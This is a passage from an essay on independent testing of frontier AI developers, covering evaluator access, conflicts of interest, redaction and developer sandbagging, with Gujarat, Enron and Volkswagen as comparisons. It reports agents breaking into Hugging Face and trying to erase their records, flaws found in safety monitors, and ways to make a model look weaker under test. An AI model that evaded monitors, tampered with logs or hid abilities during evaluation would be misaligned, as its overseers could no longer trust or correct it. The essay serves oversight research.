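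METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer, at Anthropic, and published the results in March 2026. The assessment covered only some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking them and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, describes the investigators' access in unusual detail. Redwood's chief scientist and two people from METR worked at OpenAI for six days. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

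OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as July 7 to 13. According to METR, OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI did not ask the team to examine earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence.

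The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this power meant the report was not independent.

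OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. For that visit it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a name they had thought referred to a phase of the agents' project was the name of one of the agents. If the work had ended after two days, they would have had a smaller, less representative set of records and at least one mistaken belief about them.

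The report also contains a negative finding. Many of the agents wanted to edit or delete their records after the fact, but the investigators found no case in which one succeeded. To gauge how thorough their search was, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

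But the investigators did not rule out that an agent had succeeded. OpenAI reported that agents had compromised its infrastructure between July 13 and 19, which might have given the agents new ways to alter records. The investigators had no transcripts from those days, which were outside the scope. Readers can see the exact limits of the search, which is rarely possible when a report gives only a score.

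The investigation also shows how hard it would be to review every failed run of a long evaluation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One of them missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. METR also could not rule out that the agents had misled it on purpose. Reviewers who rely on AI to check for spurious failures should therefore read a random sample themselves.

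### What inside access adds to a negative finding

Neither assessment measured a dangerous capability, so their value for capability tests is partly inferred. An embedded tester could ask the people who did the internal elicitation which setup worked best and what they would have tried with another month. The tester could also compare outside scores with the best internal ones, follow up a strange result the same afternoon, and check that the released model is the one that was tested. All of this should make testers more likely to find a capability if it exists.

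METR's work at Anthropic gives some direct support for this. Before the assessment, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such weaknesses in those systems, but one outsider found several in three weeks. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during a similar three-week test. These successes would make a later clean report from the same testers more credible, but they also suggest that such weaknesses are common.

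Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers explain any refusal. This is better than a fixed list, since nobody can predict what an investigation will need. But it would not have solved the main problem at OpenAI, because the company's own researchers could not run the model either. If employees lack access that is essential to a test, outside evaluators need more access than employees have.

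They also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessments so far have been much shorter. Three weeks, or about 15 business days, is less time than is appropriate for most ordinary model evaluations under the EU code. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

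Deeper access carries risks. Testers who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out confidential details of its design. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Embedded testers work under stronger physical security than remote ones, but they are also more likely to come across secrets. Companies can supervise them, limit what they take off site and make them wait before joining a competitor.

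Attackers can also target outside testers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer deciding whether to let METR take model data off site would have good reason to ask about both incidents.

Staff time may be the more persistent burden. OpenAI's researchers answered questions and assembled data while they were still investigating the incident themselves. Standard contracts and a designated contact can reduce this work but not eliminate it. The work is useful to a developer when it reveals weaknesses in its monitoring. If a long capability test finds nothing, the developer mainly gains credibility, so it may be less willing to host one.

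### How much readers still have to take on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions, whereas access levels describe what testers receive. At the lower assurance levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by it.

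Testers with AL3 access could still provide only low assurance. They might inspect every internal computation of a model but have only the developer's word that it is the model the public will use. To provide higher assurance, they would need evidence from elsewhere in the company, such as training records, accounts of how it used its computing power, and interviews with staff.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company's risks more broadly. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A negative finding could then expire within days if the developer gave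 the model new tools.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, even an auditor with good access has to accept some of the developer's statements without being able to check them.

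## Conflicts of interest among testers

Testers have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from what a test finds, or from whether the developer likes the report. Such a conflict can bias a report in either direction, but it damages negative findings most, because even a tester with good access and plenty of time can produce a negative finding by stopping early. Suppose a team thinks of a promising new harness on the last afternoon of a test and goes home instead of trying it. The team can truthfully report that it found no dangerous capability, and readers cannot distinguish its report or transcripts from those of a team that had run out of ideas.

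If a tester exaggerates a safety problem, others can try to reproduce the finding, and the developer has a strong reason to do so because the finding can delay a release. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to pay for checking a report that found no problems.

A team that hopes to be invited back can bias its results without being dishonest, just by judging its tenth idea for a test a little less promising than it otherwise would.

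### How a developer can influence a tester

| Source of the conflict | How it can weaken a test |
|---|---|
| Payment | A tester who lives on a developer's fees may lose them after an unwelcome report |
| Future access | Even an unpaid tester needs the developer's permission to test the next model |
| Other business | A firm that also sells services to the developer, or together with it, may risk far more income than the testing brings in |
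| Equity | Shares in the developer may lose value if a report delays a release |
| Job prospects | Testers may hope to work for the developer later |
| Control of the text | The developer can cut a finding or prevent its publication |
| Choice of tester | The developer can pick a tester who is unlikely to find much |

A tester can have several conflicts of interest at once. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some testers come from AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

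The choice of tester can bias results even if every tester is honest. Suppose the chance of danger before the test is 20%, and half of the available testers would detect a danger 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If the tester is chosen at random, a negative finding lowers the chance of danger to 9%. If the developer picks one of the weaker testers, a negative finding lowers it only to 15%.

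Developers with a right to block publication can hide alarming results, but this does not make the published clean reports less reliable. Suppose testers examine 100 systems, of which 20 are dangerous, and detect 12 of the 20. If developers block those 12 reports, the public sees 88 clean ones. Eight of these are about dangerous systems, the same number as without the blocking. But the public hears nothing about the 12 systems that testers know to be dangerous, and people who don't know that a test took place cannot infer anything from the lack of a report. Medical journals faced the same problem with drug trials, and many now require researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first patient. Developers could likewise announce each outside test when it begins.

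A developer can do more harm by editing a report than by blocking it. If the developer cuts the alarming part and lets the rest be published, an evaluation that found a safety problem can appear to have found none.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these conflicts comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment that put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one.

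Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, and many of their readings fell just below it. Independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. If all the reported violations were real, the auditors' detection probability was 7/59, or about 12%. By the formula for negative findings, a clean audit lowered the probability that a plant exceeded the limit only from 59% to 56%.

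Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, the chance of a violation after a clean audit would fall from 56% to about 20%. The same auditors also reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement probably came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

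The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence that auditors report differently when the company they audit no longer chooses and pays them, and I see no reason to expect AI testers to be different.

The size of the effect in Gujarat applies less well to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms doing routine work, while many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff joined because they worry about AI. Rechecking would also detect less bias. A second team can repeat an emissions reading with the same kind of instrument, but two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model, so mismatched scores are weaker evidence of bias. Random assignment would be harder too, because few organisations can run the most difficult tests, and a lottery might assign evaluators to tests outside their expertise,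 such as biologists to a hacking evaluation.

### Drug trials and Enron

Sponsors of drug research seem to influence results in ways that ordinary quality checks miss. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) systematically reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

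The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, such as proper randomisation, and did better on blinding. The difference in results may therefore come from choices that those checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or leaving disappointing results unpublished. AI testers make similar choices about tasks, budgets and pass marks, so a report could satisfy every item on a methods checklist and still be biased towards the developer.

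The review has two limits as evidence about AI. First, sponsors were not assigned to studies at random, so companies may have funded the more promising products. Second, a negative safety finding is more like a study that finds no side effects than one that finds a benefit, and the review is inconclusive on side effects. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results about harm, but that estimate comes from only four papers and has a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

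The best-known example of an evaluator having other business with its client comes from financial auditing. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. One scandal cannot show how often such ties corrupt an audit, but an AI developer has since adopted a closely similar arrangement.

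### Who pays the AI evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

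Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners, running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR reports that the relationship aims to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's tools, and that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. Accenture could lose work if a report made businesses distrust Anthropic's models.

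On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about embedded evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories set three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies, and no payment should depend on the findings.

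Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It may still meet the test Anthropic set in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which rules out evaluators that hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but would presumably prefer to keep it. The letter's wording is therefore the better safeguard against this kind of conflict.

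The letter's condition on payment is weaker because it excludes a bonus for a clean report but allows an ordinary fee from a developer that will later decide whether to hire the tester again. In the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, clients also chose their auditors and paid them an ordinary fee.

METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, so no AI company could put it out of business by cancelling a contract. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

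METR does depend on the companies in other ways. They give it free use of their models, and OpenAI supplied the computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation. METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The need for access may be a stronger pressure than money, because donors can replace a lost fee but only Anthropic can let METR test an unreleased Claude model.

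Critics also point to personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

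These ties give METR a possible motive for leniency, but they do not show that it has been lenient. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It did so while Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower progress. That is some, but not very strong, evidence of independence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

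### Control over what testers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations and now has three tiers of access. METR is in the highest, and six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. The approval requirement fits poorly with SecureBio's published principle that developers may not redact unfavourable results. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after its current review.

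A developer can remove much of the evidence from an evaluator's report without changing its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the new embedded programme, METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish defended the decision but accepted that it made METR's work harder to check.

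One of METR's conclusions, as McCandlish summarises it, is that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Readers have to accept this negative finding largely on METR's authority, although they do know that important evidence is missing. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, required much less trust of this kind, because METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it.

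Readers had less protection when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything from it.

OpenAI offered better terms in November, when it announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo, its agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

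| Test | What the developer controls | What the testers can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Redaction of sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR's report on Anthropic's research speed | Redaction of any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depend on them |
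| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Redaction within narrow categories, with no veto over findings | That they disagree with a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approval before publication | Nothing without Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Requests to redact confidential information, including evidence | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The restriction keeps rumours out of the report, but also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that testers may be unable to get from the model or its records.

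Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign for its independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a financial reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

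Testers inside a company also rely on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an internal investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

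The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason for his firing was the way he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

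OpenAI has declined to discuss the cases in detail, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals may weaken future tests. Employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed will probably say less, so testers may never hear about the harness that worked best or the result that worried the internal team.

Under the November programme, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to additional employees. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise of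 employee-like access.

### Standards, pooled funding and laws

Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for outside tests. It includes questions about how the test took place and about conflicts of interest. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had agreed to five days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. Readers of the disclosure can therefore give less weight to a negative finding.

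Disclosure does not give testers the power to demand more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A tester who insists on 20 days may lose the work to one who accepts four.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, rather than the AI companies, select and pay the testers. The companies would contribute to the fund, for instance 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. By Koivula and Tlaie's estimate, a leading company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million. Testers who work with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

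A fund financed by AI companies, with testers rotating among developers, is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat system. It would remove a tester's direct dependence on one company's fees. But the companies together would still finance the fund, and they could threaten to leave if contributions are voluntary. After each rotation, new testers would also need time to learn how to get good results from an unfamiliar developer's models. The fund would also have to secure access to the models, which money alone does not provide.

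*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. The law also requires developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Such an audit can show whether a company meets its obligations, but it doesn't test whether the company's model is dangerous, and the developer still hires the auditor.

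In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and a bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. The policy nonprofit Fathom had proposed in 2025 that the government license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, also includes these organisations as a key provision. Fathom helped to draft the act, and OpenAI has expressed support for that provision.

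Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start approving whatever they see. Licensing evaluators would help because lax ones could lose their licences. But if developers can choose their evaluator, they can still pick the most lenient one with a licence.

The voluntary White House accord lets each company decide how to carry out its pledge to work with an outside auditor. OpenAI presents its November assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

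### Testers who benefit from finding danger

Some testers may instead be biased towards reporting danger. An organisation whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may raise money more easily after an alarming report than a reassuring one. A company that sells security products gains when customers feel unsafe, and a researcher may get more attention for a jailbreak than for a month of failed attempts.

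*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and that much of this money was meant to prevent AI from destroying humanity. Bak-Coleman also finds the same people holding roles in several organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman considers the network closely tied to the AI industry too, so its members may feel pressure both to find risks and to play them down.

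A tester that wants to alarm people can usually do so without inventing results. It can put the most frightening figure in the headline, as METR could have done by reporting only the time horizon of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. It can also construct a scenario that pushes a model towards bad behaviour and then describe that behaviour as typical, or publish its alarming results and withhold the reassuring ones. False alarms can delay useful products and lead developers to spend money on the wrong safeguards, and people who have heard several may ignore a correct warning.

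A negative finding is more convincing from a tester that would benefit from finding a danger than from one that hopes for another contract, because the first has more reason to keep looking. Redwood Research exists to reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI, yet its researcher Alex Mallen told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. His statement deserves more weight than the same statement from a developer's press office.

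The argument holds only if such testers publish searches that found nothing as readily as searches that found problems. Otherwise, readers learn about the problems but not how many searches found none. Announcing tests in advance would therefore help against both biases.

### Whether publication and replication are enough

Publishing test materials works fairly well against exaggeration. If testers release their prompts, harness and transcripts, a sceptic can check whether the model did what the testers claim and whether the scenario was fair. When the details are too dangerous to release, a second qualified team can check them in private.

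A report that wrongly finds no safety problems is hard to correct because a second team needs the same checkpoint, similar access and enough time to try what the first team did not, and it usually has to get all of these from the developer. The developer's control over the report's text can make correction harder still. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. Without such a statement, a second team may not know which part of the work to repeat.

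A successful replication may add little if the two teams are too similar. Suppose each team detects 60% of dangers. If their failures are independent, two teams both miss a danger 16% of the time, and five teams all miss it only 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the methods all the teams use cannot detect a quarter of dangers, and that each team finds 80% of the rest. Each team still detects 60% overall, but two teams both miss a danger 28% of the time, and five teams all miss it 25% of the time. A second team with different methods, funders and professional connections is therefore worth more than several that resemble the first.

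A regulator or pooled fund could also use rechecks like those in Gujarat. It could choose some negative findings at random, give another team more time with the same model, and pay that team extra for any danger the first had missed. If it rechecked one report in five and the second team found 60% of the missed dangers, each false negative would have a 12% chance of being caught. A tester who produced ten of them would have a 72% chance of being caught at least once. Honest testers also miss things, so a single miss would not prove bias, but a tester who missed far more than others with similar access would have to explain why.

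Having a second team repeat an evaluation can expose a careless or compromised tester only if that team gets a model that shows its real abilities. If the developer has made the test version look weaker than the model it will release, both teams can work carefully and honestly and still report the same false negative.

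## How a developer could make its system look weaker under test

Developer sandbagging happens when a company deliberately makes its own system underperform in a test. Suppose two companies' models each score 4% on the same hacking test. The first company trained its model to fail such tasks. Because of an engineer's mistake, the second gave the testers a harness that crashes on long tasks. Only the first company sandbagged, but the scores don't show this. The second would also be sandbagging if it discovered the crash and kept quiet because the low score suited it. Proof of intent would have to come from training records, emails and instructions to staff.

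Someone who only wants to know how dangerous the two models are may not care about intent, since both scores are equally misleading. Intent matters more once somebody points out the fault, because an honest developer will fix the harness, while one that wants a low score has a reason to explain the fault away.

### Reasons to hide an ability and reasons to show it

A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can oblige a developer to build expensive safeguards, delay a release or deal with a regulator. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists mandatory evaluations, reporting of computing power, and restrictions on deployment as things a model could avoid by hiding its abilities. That list is about models that sandbag on their own initiative, but developers have a plainer motive, because they pay for the safeguards and lose revenue when a release is delayed. *Auditing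 Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may train models to subvert these evaluations.

Developers also have reasons not to sandbag. A model that looks weak attracts fewer customers and investors. Employees may reveal the sandbagging. Once the model is public, users may find that it can do things it appeared unable to do in testing.

These reasons count most against making a model look weak at everything. A developer could advertise an excellent programming model and still hide its knowledge of pathogens, which few customers want and few users will test. Hacking ability is harder to hide, because it overlaps with programming ability and because security companies will pay for it.

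A negative finding is less reassuring if a developer with a dangerous model would be likely to sandbag. A developer with a harmless model has nothing to hide. In the earlier example, a negative finding from the strong test lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 3.4%. If 5% of developers with a dangerous model would hide the danger completely, the finding would lower it only to 4.4%, and if 30% would, only to 9.1%.

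### Six routes to a low score

Each route has an innocent version, so the table also lists the evidence that would help to tell them apart.

| Route | Innocent explanation | Evidence it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a weaker checkpoint | The final version was not ready | Dated records of a stronger version; a released model that does much better on the same tasks |
| Training the model to fail the test's own tasks | Safety training on similar questions had a side effect | Test tasks with wrong answers in the training data; much better results on new tasks of equal difficulty |
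| Leaving refusals on | The developer wanted a test of the product as users get it | Refusals in the transcripts; a helpful-only version that the developer used for its own tests |
| Giving poor setup advice | The advice came from a team with other uses in mind | An internal harness that scores much higher than the recommended one |
| Restricting time or budget | The launch date was close, or computing power was scarce | Scores still rising at the limit; internal tests with far larger budgets |
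| Improving the model after the test | Developers update their models all the time | A jump in scores soon after the test; plans for the improvement that predate it |

Testers can usually see that a model is refusing or that they have only four days, and they can report it. Bad advice is harder to notice, because testers may never learn that better advice existed. Detecting a weaker checkpoint or a later improvement requires testing the released model too.

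Training a model to fail particular tasks is the hardest method to detect from the test alone. METR's 2024 guidelines mention that outside evaluators might be concerned that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of the relevant abilities. According to METR, active elicitation makes this harder to do, because testers try to improve the model instead of accepting its first answers.

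The guidelines also suggest a check that needs no inside information. A model's success rate should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. If it often fails easy tasks, something may be wrong with the setup. A crudely sandbagged model might fail this check, but a developer could get around the check by making the model fail only the harder tasks, as a model that was actually weaker would.

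Comparing a model's scores on known and new tasks is probably a better check. When a test's tasks have leaked into a model's training data, the model usually does better on them than on new tasks of the same difficulty. A model that solves 5% of the known tasks and 40% of comparable new ones shows the opposite pattern. Safety training could cause this innocently, for instance if the developer used the known tasks to teach the model what to refuse, but the refusals would then appear in the transcripts.

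### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that could detect when it was being tested. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not build one that met the limits and also attracted enough customers, so they decided to cheat the test with software.

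In the official laboratory test, a car follows a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from this sequence and, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, from the position of the steering wheel, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

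Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the limit from the 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times the limit from the 3.0-litre engines.

Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail. The engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2014, they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also made the detection more reliable by adding the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

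The first evidence against the company came from a small outside study that the International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned from West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions (CAFEE). In slides about the project, CAFEE (2019) puts the award at about $69,000 and says that "serendipity played a major role".

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down hills. California's air regulator, CARB, tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

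| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | A little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

The researchers had ruled out some ordinary explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts, which normally raise emissions, could not explain the results. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, mostly on highways, where it averaged six times the limit.

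A gap between laboratory and road emissions did not prove that anyone had cheated. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three to four times the laboratory level would not surprise him. The X5's result in the hills also shows how much driving conditions can affect emissions. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. Their study gave regulators a large discrepancy to investigate, and proof of intent came later.

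CARB, working with the EPA, tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees responded with data and presentations in which they blamed innocent technical problems. The EPA issued its violation notice on September 18, 2015.

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including importing cars using false statements. It also agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. Volkswagen says the scandal has cost it about €33 billion, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

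In May 2025, a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). They appealed. cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that the court has provisionally halted the case against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because he is not fit to stand trial. Winterkorn denies any criminal responsibility.

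A week after the violation notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software. The settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

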